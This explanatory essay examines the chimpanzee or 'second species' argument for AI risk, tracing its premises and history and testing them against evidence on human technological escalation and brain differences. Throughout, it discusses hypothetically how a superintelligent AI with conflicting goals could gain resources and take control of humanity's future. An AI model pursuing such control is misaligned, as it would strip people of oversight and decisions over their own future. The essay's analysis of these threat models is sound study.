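# From Chimpanzees to Humans to AI: The Argument That Intelligence Turns Small Means into Control of the World

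## What the argument claims and where it came from

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor and have brains of much the same design, but humans decide how much forest chimpanzees keep and which of them live in zoos. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) warn that if a modest advantage in intelligence put one kind of ape in control of the planet, machines more intelligent than people could take that control away, even if the machines started with very little. The comparison has several names, including the "gorilla problem" and the "second species argument".

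The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in the first essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls it the most succinct argument for AI risk and gets it down to one line: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can.) Carlsmith's slightly longer version has a single premise, that such systems would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith admits that this is far from airtight. In full, the reasoning needs at least five premises:

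1. Humans control the Earth and chimpanzees do not. Hardly anyone disputes this, though what one may infer from it depends on how that control grew.
2. The cause of the difference is intelligence. The main rival explanation is culture, the stock of knowledge that no single human could have invented alone. It is also an open question whether one case supports a general rule.
3. The difference between the two kinds of mind is small beside the difference in power. To test this one has to know how far apart the minds really are and, if they are close, how a small difference could have such a large effect.
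4. Humans started with almost nothing, so a lack of physical means is no lasting barrier. For software, the matter to settle is how an AI could gain physical means and what would limit it.
5. AI could come to stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. One test is whether AI development would show the same jump that human evolution did. Another is what AI agents have already done with small starting resources.

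Some versions of the argument use fewer premises. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart of AI Impacts, has three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future; AI will be that species. It does not claim that a small advantage in intelligence is enough, or that a species can gain control after starting with few means. Adding those two premises makes the argument more alarming, because an AI would then need a smaller lead and its lack of initial resources would not stop it, but it also gives critics more to dispute.

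### Four uses of the comparison

Authors put the chimpanzees to four different uses, and evidence that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

The argument usually claims only that the smarter side dominates. In a 2015 talk that Grace, Young and Hart quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, given that they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. His answer doesn't depend on how wide the gap in intelligence is, or on what either side owned at the start.

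The argument's second use is to show that an intelligent agent can start with few resources and acquire many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work appears throughout this history, wrote *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) for people who doubt that an AI could do anything interesting over the internet until somebody builds it a robot body. He points out that humans also started without steel, guns or money, and made all of them.

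Bostrom's talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, also contains the best-known statement of the idea that small differences can matter enormously. Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo (the chimpanzee's closest relative) who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, with the physicist Ed Witten. He said their brains are basically the same, though one is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. He argued that the differences cannot be too complicated, because only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. He concluded that relatively minor changes took us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental ballistic missiles. This inference from elapsed time is better than the usual one from shared genes. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, notes that gorillas and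 humans share almost 98% of their genes, but a percentage of genes is a poor measure of how much two minds differ.

Another part of the argument is that the weaker side cannot understand the stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted by 2006, published in 2008), Yudkowsky imagines the rest of the ecosphere looking at early humans and seeing no hint that the soft pink creatures would one day go about in tanks. By analogy, people should not expect to list in advance the moves that a much smarter opponent would make. They may still be able to predict the outcome, as Yudkowsky illustrates with a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict which turns the friend will take, but can predict with confidence that they will arrive.

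That is true, but the passenger knows where the friend wants to go and has seen many people drive to airports, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence pursue anything. Of the four uses, this is the hardest to test. Being unable to imagine how an AI would win is not proof that it could not, nor is it evidence that it would.

One use of the argument can fail while another still holds. If chimpanzee and human minds turned out to differ enormously, Bostrom's claim that the changes between them were minor would be false, but an AI that surpassed people by an equally enormous margin would still be a worry. If software could never work its way up from an internet connection to factories, that would be no reassurance about an AI that companies and armies had already given control of the factories.

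### How the comparison developed

The oldest text in this line of thought dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". As MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises the idea, AI beyond some threshold would snowball and leave human abilities far behind. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was "docile enough"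 to explain how to keep it under control.

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge questioned that proviso in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In his view, people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit, a robin or a chimpanzee can use a person as one. Chimpanzees are one of three animals in this comparison, which illustrates a conclusion Vinge reached by other means.

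Yudkowsky's chapter and essay made the human species the evidence for the argument. Good had forecast an intelligence explosion, which had never happened, whereas the rise of humans was a past case of a new kind of mind changing what was possible on Earth. It also made the argument depend less on self-improvement, because humans gained control of the planet without redesigning their own brains. Someone who doubts that an AI could rewrite itself into something far smarter therefore still has to answer the comparison with humans.

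Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book (2014) referred more broadly to "many animal species". Bostrom added that humans have the advantage of making the first move. Gorillas had no part in designing people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the comparison the gorilla problem and framed it as a question, which The Next Web's review reports as whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines that are substantially more intelligent.

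The most careful version came a year later, in Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo, then an AI safety researcher, found the early arguments less relevant to modern machine learning and the later ones scattered and brief. Ngo coined the phrase "second species" argument and credited Russell with the same idea. Ngo was also more specific about how intelligence led to power, arguing that it let humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AI would threaten human control by becoming better at those tasks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, opens with a chapter on intelligence titled "Humanity's Special Power".

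### Control, superintelligence and intelligence

Control is the degree to which an agent or group decides what happens to its surroundings and to others. It doesn't depend on numbers, since bacteria far outnumber humans but don't have it. As a workable sign of control, Grace and colleagues note that when humans and other animals want the same land for different things, humans tend to get what they want. Humans don't always prevail, since rats and mosquitoes persist in many places where people don't want them.

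A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Bostrom defines it, in a definition Fitch quotes in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth matters because, as Grace and colleagues point out, a calculator is better than everyone at sums but has no power over anyone. Picturing intelligence as a ladder, with chimpanzees below humans and AI above, may also mislead about breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity. On that view, excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, are not enough to infer broad ability, and a failure at something obvious does not rule it out. An AI could then be far above people on some tasks and below them on others for a long time, and comparing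 whole species would be a crude guide to whether people or AI would come out ahead.

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to predict what will happen and to choose actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of problem. It includes charm and strategic cunning as well as book-learning, because they too depend on the brain. Psychologists measure a "g factor", a statistical abstraction from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Yudkowsky compares differences in g among humans to millimetre differences in height among giants. The chimpanzee comparison concerns the much larger difference in intelligence between humans in general and chimpanzees.

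Yudkowsky and Soares call the two halves of the definition prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, begins by comparing intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that anything that does the work of intelligence is likewise intelligent, whatever is inside it.

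Prediction is the easier half to measure, but the obvious scoring rule rewards overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and must report some probability q. If the reward is the probability given to whatever turns out to be true, the expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. That is largest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. (Honest reporting earns 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.8. The supplement's figure of 0.64 for honest reporting leaves out the times when the sky is not blue.) If the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, the expected reward is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.8, the forecaster's honest estimate. Logarithms also add where probabilities multiply, so "blue and dry" gets the same total score whether it is treated as one question or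 two. Given a good scoring rule and the same reality to check against, minds that start from the same information should converge on the same forecasts as they improve.

Steering has no such anchor, since two equally skilled generals on opposite sides may want opposite results. The formal background is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which ranks outcomes and attaches weights to them. The theorem places almost no limit on which outcomes the function ranks highly. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter.

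### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks this definition is a trick. In *Reason*'s review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Chilson writes that it merges understanding with acting and so "builds their conclusion into their premise". If intelligence includes steering, then the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will shape the world is a tautology, not a hypothesis about AI. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without controlling the traffic. Besides prediction, steering requires feedback, memory, some means of acting, and goals that persist.

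The best reply is that the definition leaves open both what a system steers and where it steers it. Stockfish, a chess program, steers chessboards toward checkmate better than any human can, and it has no influence on anything else. It still does the work of intelligence in a narrow domain, so the definition alone does not imply that an intelligent system shapes the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that others may use the word "intelligence" differently ("Words are just words"). If it is replaced with "prediction and steering", the claim is that companies may build machines that do both extremely well across a very wide range of problems. That is a claim about the world, and it could be false. Chilson's next objection supports this reply. The review observes that markets both predict and steer, and that they have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. If so, something can meet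 the definition without causing catastrophe.

The underlying factual dispute is whether prediction occurs without steering in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that very good prediction requires some steering. To predict physics, for example, a system has to design experiments, notice halfway through that its magnets are too weak, and change the plan. Chilson answers that this shows only that some predictions require a system to act, and that a weather model able to run experiments would still not control the weather. That seems fair. Chilson is less convincing in describing language models as prediction without steering, with traditional, hand-built components handling the goal-setting and planning of AI "agents". Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to carry out tasks over many steps, and much of the planning happens inside the trained network.

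The second premise, that intelligence is the cause of human control, risks a more serious circularity. If intelligence is the ability to bring about one's goals, and control is deciding what happens, then "humans are in control because they are intelligent" comes close to "humans get their way because they are able to get their way". A reader of Ngo's report raised a version of this objection to AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Under that definition, more intelligence can never be a handicap overall, but whether it can be should be settled by evidence. The reader gave the example of a group that trusts a provably dim member more than a clever one. Ngo liked the example and agreed that it would be more useful to define intelligence by mental processes, such as planning and abstraction.

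Ngo's comments also suggest a way to repair the argument. In Legg's framework, the body is part of the environment and the agent only sends it instructions, so a stronger arm does not make anyone smarter. The same reasoning can extend to tools, money and allies if we define a difference in intelligence as the difference in what two minds achieve across many problems when they start with the same resources. The second premise then becomes a causal claim that evidence could overturn. For example, finding that a human without any inherited knowledge did little better than a chimpanzee would cast doubt on it.

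### Ability and goals

All five premises concern what an AI could do, but catastrophe also depends on what it would try to do. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. "A powerful AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it" and "a powerful AI could save millions of lives, therefore we should" both make the same mistake. So does Grace and colleagues' three-step version, which treats humans losing control and the future losing most of its value as a single step. The second loss follows from the first only if whoever gains control wants something much worse.

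Ngo fills the gap with four separate premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future as a result. The human case gives only limited support for the second and third. Ngo points out in the conclusion that intelligence alone did not produce human success, which also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Natural selection gave humans that drive, but we can't tell from the history of apes whether training gives an AI anything like it.

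Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by distinguishing between their two halves of intelligence. More data and computing power will tend to correct an AI's mistaken predictions, because it can check them against reality. Nothing comparable pulls its goals toward what people would call good, so greater ability is no reason to expect better aims. This does not show that the aims would be bad. For that, MIRI's overview argues from indifference, since human survival uses up scarce resources and an AI without malice may have other uses for them. The comparison with chimpanzees illustrates both indifference and care. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the chimpanzees in it, while other people protect forests because they want chimpanzees to live.

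Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs, and next most confident that misaligned agents of that kind would gain control. He is less confident that the AIs' goals would conflict with human ones, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He judges each claim assuming that the claims before it in the argument hold.

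## From bare hands to industry: how human control grew

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines how a sceptic might have judged early humans. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and humans had soft fingers. The sceptic has good reasons to dismiss them. Cutting stone takes steel, and a human body gets nowhere near hot enough to melt metal. DNA is far too small for fingers to grip. To fly across continents, humans would have to evolve the ability, which would take at least another ten million years.

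The onlooker is right about human bodies but wrong to assume that people can do only what their bodies do directly. People can also use what they have to get what they lack. That is how they got steel, guns and money, the last of which works only because people keep believing in it.

Yudkowsky says little about the steps between the soft fingers and the footprints on the Moon, but the fourth premise, that a lack of physical means is no lasting barrier, depends on them. These steps happen through escalation, in which people use each gain in means to obtain larger means. A furnace that makes iron for a bigger furnace is an example, while a knife used only to cut meat is not.

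### From stone to silicon

The growth of human control starts with stone tools. Striking one stone against another at the right angle breaks off a flake with an edge sharper than any human tooth or nail, which lets a small ape butcher a large carcass. Archaeologists call the earliest widespread tools of this kind the Oldowan. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) dates the oldest Oldowan sites to between 2.9 and 2.6 million years ago. The paper describes a site in Kenya with tools at three levels that span about 300,000 years. The toolmakers there chose particular kinds of rock, and some of the bones have butchery marks. Their technique stayed much the same while the climate changed.

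According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, stone technology remained at this very simple stage for well over a million years, with no sign of gradual improvement, and orangutans can make such tools unprompted if they have the right stones. Perhaps early toolmakers kept forgetting the skill and having to start again. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for such lapses by testing whether any gap between the dates of African Oldowan sites was too long to fit the usual spacing. The longest gap was about 180,000 years, and none was statistically significant. They infer that toolmaking was continuous from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The test compares each gap with only five or ten neighbouring sites, so it could miss a long lapse, and they acknowledge that groups may have routinely lost and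 reinvented the skill. But if they are right, our ancestors kept the technique for more than a million years and hardly improved it.

Chimpanzees also show that having tools does not by itself start an escalation. *The chimpanzee Stone Age* (Yong, 2008) describes stones that chimpanzees in Ivory Coast used to crack nuts more than 4,000 years ago. Some 200 generations later, chimpanzees still crack nuts the same way. Stone hammers get them more nuts but have not yet led to better hammers.

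*The discovery of fire by humans* places the earliest possible traces of humans using fire in Kenya about 1.5 million years ago, though at one of the two sites there a natural blaze is hard to rule out. The evidence from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, about a million years old, is better because lightning rarely starts fires inside caves. Making fire is harder than keeping it going. Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) reports baked soil, cracked flint axes and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives sparks when struck, from a site about 415,000 years old at Barnham in England. Pyrite is rare in that area, so somebody probably brought it there on purpose.

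Fire gave people warmth, cooked food, protection from predators and a way to change materials. *Burn Selection* (Cuddihy, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the rising temperatures people reached with it. By 164,000 years ago, people in South Africa were heating a stone called silcrete to 300–400°C, which makes it easier to flake. This was a small escalation, since people were using one tool to get better at making another.

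Soft clay turns permanently hard at around 700°C. Roughly 20,000 years ago, potters in China were firing clay into vessels that could hold water and stand in a fire. Later potters built kilns by putting clay walls around the fire, which kept in heat that an open fire loses. Clay can also line a furnace or hold molten metal.

People first smelted copper about 7,000 years ago, which required temperatures above 1,100°C. They heated charcoal with a copper ore such as malachite, a green stone. Heat turns malachite into copper oxide, and carbon monoxide from the burning charcoal removes the oxygen, leaving metal. *The Beginning of Metallurgy in the Southern Levant* reports that people in Anatolia were already using malachite for pigments and ornaments between about 10,500 and 8,800 BCE, and later hammered beads from naturally occurring pure copper. Mining, processing and casting began only around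 5000 BCE, according to *The earliest lead ore processing in Europe*, which finds no single region of origin and stresses how quickly the knowledge spread. Smiths could melt and recast a broken copper axe, which they couldn't do with a stone one.

Iron is harder to free from its ore but makes much stronger tools, and in the eighteenth century people also used it to build machine tools, which cut metal more steadily than a hand can. In the 1770s the English ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring accurate iron cylinders. James Watt needed them for his steam engine, because badly bored cylinders let steam leak around the piston. In 1776 one of Watt's first engines blew air into Wilkinson's blast furnace, so a machine made with iron was helping to make more iron.

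Chip factories start with very pure silicon, which comes from quartz. Their machines, which run on earlier chips, print circuits with details far smaller than a bacterium by shining light through a patterned mask. Engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. Chips also run the instruments that let people read DNA, whose molecules are too small to manipulate by hand.

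Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, put this kind of growth into an equation. Let T be the total mass of buildings, roads, machines and other human-made things in use. If existing things help to make new ones, then

dT/dt = cT,

where c is the growth rate. With a constant c, T grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/c years. Since 1900 the best fit is c = 0.036 a year, or one doubling about every 20 years. Chemists call a process whose products speed it up autocatalytic. A termite mound is different. It helps to build other mounds only by keeping termites alive, so the mass of mounds stays tied to the mass of termites. Human-made things have outgrown their makers, from 18 tonnes per person to 140 in about a century.

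The good fit doesn't prove that tools caused the growth. Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that fossil fuels, a larger workforce and better organisation also affect c. They add that autocatalysis does not imply autonomy, because people still have to build and maintain the machines.

### How late the growth came

The table starts from the oldest claimed stone tools, although some archaeologists question claims of tools more than 3 million years old. The last column shows how much of the period between that starting point and today remained at each date.

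| Date | Event | Time still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Oldest claimed stone tools | 100% |
| 1 million years ago | Controlled fire in a cave | 30% |
| 415,000 years ago | Fire-making at Barnham | 13% |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* | 9% |
| 20,000 years ago | Pottery | 0.6% |
| 12,000 years ago | Farming | 0.4% |
| 7,000 years ago | Copper smelting | 0.2% |
| 1776 | Watt's engine at work in industry | 0.008% |
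| 1969 | Moon landing | 0.002% |

*Homo sapiens* comes late in the table. Stone tools were about 3 million years old when our species appeared, and other kinds of human were already using fire, so we did not start from bare hands. Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, says the people at Barnham were probably early Neanderthals, although the site has no human fossils and the identification rests on a skull of similar age from elsewhere. Early tools may also have helped produce the intelligence that later improved them. Cooked food gives more energy for less chewing, and Cuddihy and colleagues note that human brains grew from nearly twice the size of a modern chimpanzee's by volume 1.8 million years ago to nearly three times by 200,000 years ago, but they caution that nobody can be sure fire was the cause.

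Population growth is another way to look at the timing. Growing from 4 million people to 8 billion takes almost exactly 11 doublings (2¹¹ = 2,048), which over 12,000 years averages roughly 1,100 years per doubling. The starting figure is uncertain. *Circling the drain* gives about 4 million people 11,000 years ago, but that number comes from earlier estimates. The result does not depend on it much, since starting from 1 million gives 13 doublings of about 920 years each, and starting from 10 million gives 9.6 doublings of about 1,240 years.

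The average doubling time is misleading mainly because growth sped up, and less because the estimates are uncertain. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* puts the population at about 600 million in 1700. Based on that figure, the first 7.2 doublings took about 1,600 years each, and the 3.7 since then have taken about 86 years each. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* points out that the population grew from one billion to eight billion (three doublings) in barely two centuries.

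The total mass of human-made things shows the same late rise, even more sharply. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that this mass grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the time since farming began, so it took about 700 years or longer to double. The modern growth rate cannot have lasted long. If it had always applied, the whole world would have had only one tonne of human-made things in the Middle Ages, nearly 4,000 years after the Egyptians built the Great Pyramid of Giza, which alone weighs about 6 million tonnes. The world now adds roughly the mass of 20 such pyramids every day.

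### What humans control now

Some 2 million years ago there were probably only a few hundred thousand humans, about as many as there are wild chimpanzees today. Estimates of the chimpanzee population commonly range from about 170,000 to 300,000, so there are now at least 27,000 people for every wild chimpanzee.

People make up 36% of the world's mammal biomass (the combined weight of all mammals), livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that as recently as the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half.

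People also increased the total mass of land mammals. It was perhaps 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and has since grown about ninefold, which Our World in Data attributes to fossil fuels, fertiliser, better crops and cleared land. The early figure is unreliable, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises media and campaigners for ignoring the uncertainty in such estimates. If there were many more wild grazers before people spread, the total has grown less and the loss of wild animals is larger.

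Human-made things weigh about a trillion tonnes. Buildings make up roughly half of that, and transport infrastructure a third. Scientific American's *Human-Made Stuff Now Outweighs All Life on Earth* reports that human-made things weighed only 3% of the dry weight of all living things in 1900 and equalled it around 2020, give or take six years. People use about 20 terawatts of power, or around 2,500 watts each. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the average person uses about 25 times as much power outside the body as inside it.

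Travel is another measure of human control. Researchers multiplied the weight of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that people's movement is 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, and that their walking alone is six times as much. The underlying paper, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, puts the uncertainty for wild land animals at about threefold. Even if the true animal figure is three times the estimate, human walking still exceeds it.

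These quantities are evidence of human control rather than control itself. Cattle account for 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than people, but people choose how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die. Humans also outnumber chimpanzees by 27,000 to one, but that ratio matters less than the fact that human decisions about logging or farmland can change how many chimpanzees there are, while no decision by chimpanzees could do the same to humans.

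### Hands, dry land and other advantages

Human intelligence had useful bodies, social groups and natural resources to work with. Human hands can grip a stone hard enough to strike another one, and can also hold a needle. Walking upright leaves the hands free. People also throw far better than other apes, and sweating lets them keep running in the heat. They live on land, in air that lets wood burn. They live in groups, which later grew large enough for some members to make metal full time while others grew the food. Some wild grasses and herd animals were suitable for farming. Ores and coal, which intelligence could not have created, were within reach of people with simple tools.

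Dolphins have large brains, live in groups and learn from one another, and some use sponges as tools. But they have no hands, and fire doesn't burn under water, so they can't make pottery or smelt metal. Elephants live on land, in families that stay together for decades, and they can pick up small objects with their trunks. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much in total as all wild land mammals do now, according to the Weizmann Institute, but elephants have never made fire or farmed. Octopuses have eight flexible arms and can solve puzzles. But most live only a few years, largely alone, and mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so an octopus that discovered something useful would have nobody to teach.

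Animals like dolphins show that the obvious route to industry, through fire and metal, needs a particular kind of body in a particular kind of place. We can't tell from them whether a human mind in a dolphin's body would have got anywhere, because they differ from people in mind as well as body. Yudkowsky would answer that intelligence is the ability to find routes nobody expected, and perhaps clever dolphins would have found one. Nobody knows of such a route, which is weak evidence either way.

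Chimpanzees are a better comparison than dolphins because they share more of humans' bodily advantages. They have grasping hands, live on land in groups, and on the savanna forage where natural fires have burned. The case for a mental difference is therefore stronger, whether that difference lies in individual intelligence or in the ability to pass on and build up knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because chimpanzees' hands are worse at fine work and they cannot walk far upright.

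Our own species is also a useful test, because the brain stayed much the same while the results changed enormously. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for some 288,000 of them nobody farmed. Then, after the last ice age, people in several distant parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years. A warmer and steadier climate, perhaps together with accumulated knowledge, is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in everyone's brain. Intelligence may have been necessary for farming, but it did not by itself determine when farming began.

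### Slow, and the work of many

The fourth premise holds as a claim about what is possible. The human lineage began with hands and stones and ended up with furnaces, chips and rockets, making nearly all the means it needed along the way. Its history is a counterexample to the claim that an agent without steel can never get it.

But no individual ever went from bare hands to industry alone. The people who smelted copper had learned from potters, and a modern engineer depends on miners, farmers and power stations. Galbraith and colleagues note that without the human-made world, no more than a few million people could get food, water and shelter. That is close to the estimated population before farming. It suggests that the other eight billion owe their lives to the tools and knowledge people have accumulated, rather than to being cleverer than their ancestors.

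It is less clear what this slowness implies. Humans were very fast by the standards of evolution, which is Yudkowsky's point about the onlooker who expected flight to take ten million years. People wore malachite beads for thousands of years before anyone smelted copper from the stone, though smelting takes only hours. A more intelligent agent might have shortened that wait, at least once hot enough furnaces existed. Thinking faster would have done much less to shorten the time it takes to raise children, clear fields or dig mines. How quickly a more intelligent agent could repeat the climb depends on how much of the delay came from missing ideas and how much from slow processes like these. An AI would also start in a world where mines and factories already exist.

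## How far apart chimpanzee and human minds are

The third premise is that the difference between chimpanzee and human minds is small compared with the difference in power. Bostrom supports it by comparing brains, and in his talk he describes Ed Witten's as only a little larger than Kanzi's. Other writers on AI risk give a much larger difference, putting the human brain at three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

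### Brain size, neurons and energy

Measured by the volume inside the skull, the average human brain is about 3.3 times the size of the average chimpanzee's. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives averages of 405 ml for chimpanzees and 1,330 ml for living humans. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a range of 307 to 461 ml for individual chimpanzees, so an average human brain is 2.9 to 4.3 times the size of a particular chimpanzee's.

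"Four times" fits other comparisons better. Xiang, Crow and Roberts (2019), in *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size*, scanned 91 people and 78 chimpanzees. The human cerebrum, the large folded part that makes up most of the brain, was 1.57 times as long, 1.57 times as high and 1.54 times as wide as the chimpanzee's. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of 3.8 for the volume of a box drawn around the cerebrum, not for the volume of the whole brain. Tattersall and colleagues also write of a fourfold expansion, but they mean the growth of brains in the human lineage over seven million years, starting from ancestors whose brains were smaller than a living chimpanzee's.

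Brain volume is a crude measure because some animals pack neurons much more densely than others. An elephant's brain is two to three times as large as a human's, yet *The elephant brain in numbers* puts its cerebral cortex, the outer layer heavily involved in perception and planning, at 5.6 billion neurons, fewer than the 8 billion estimated for a chimpanzee. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) sampled 742 places in half of one chimpanzee's cortex and estimated that it held 3.7 billion neurons, or 7.4 billion for both halves. Though based on a single animal, this is close to the other estimate. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human cortex about 16 billion neurons, only about twice as many as a chimpanzee's.

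Herculano-Houzel, in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain and predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee's. In all the rodents and primates measured, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, a human brain uses 516 kcal a day and a chimpanzee's uses 168. The extra 348 kcal is a lot for an ape living on raw fruit and leaves, and natural selection is unlikely to have kept an organ that uses so much energy unless it brought some benefit. Humans can sustain such a brain partly because they burn about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos of the same size and activity.

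| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume inside the skull | 405 ml | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion (predicted) | 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 7.4 billion | 16 billion | 2.2 |
| Energy used by the brain each day | 168 kcal (calculated) | 516 kcal | 3.1 |

Bostrom's claim that chimpanzee and human brains are basically the same is better supported. Vickery, Hopkins and colleagues (2020), in *Chimpanzee brain morphometry utilizing standardized MRI preprocessing and macroanatomical annotations*, note that the major folds match closely despite the difference in size. Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

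Some of the brain's proportions may have changed. Many accounts of human intelligence give a special role to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, but *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) finds that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. In *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025), Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara compared scans of ten humans, ten chimpanzees and ten macaques and found that the region takes up a larger share of the human brain. Both results could be right, since a region can grow in volume without gaining a larger share of the neurons. The human brain also tends to be slightly twisted, with the right side sticking out further at the front and the left side further at the back. Xiang and colleagues found this combination in 60% of people and 31% of chimpanzees,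 whose asymmetries looked random.

None of this measures how far apart the two minds are. Tattersall and colleagues put the average brain of *Homo sapiens* in the last ice age at 1,499 ml, so human brains have since shrunk by 11%, while people took up farming, writing and science. Neanderthals averaged 1,415 ml, also more than today's average. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that modern human thought departed from the long trend toward larger brains rather than being its culmination.

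### Why a small genetic distance can mislead

Chimpanzees and humans last shared an ancestor 7 to 8 million years ago, by the estimate Vickery and colleagues use. In *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome* (2005), the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium counted about 35 million single-letter differences between the two species' DNA, or 1.2% of the letters it could align. It also found about 5 million places where one species has gained or lost a stretch of DNA. Most of these differences probably have no effect on the body, so the effects of the rest are what matter.

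In one London family, a one-letter change in the FOXP2 gene left about half the members of three generations with severe difficulty in speaking. The case shows that we can't judge the size of a genetic change's effect by the number of letters changed. It provides only part of the support Bostrom's argument needs, because it is easier to break an ability than to create one.

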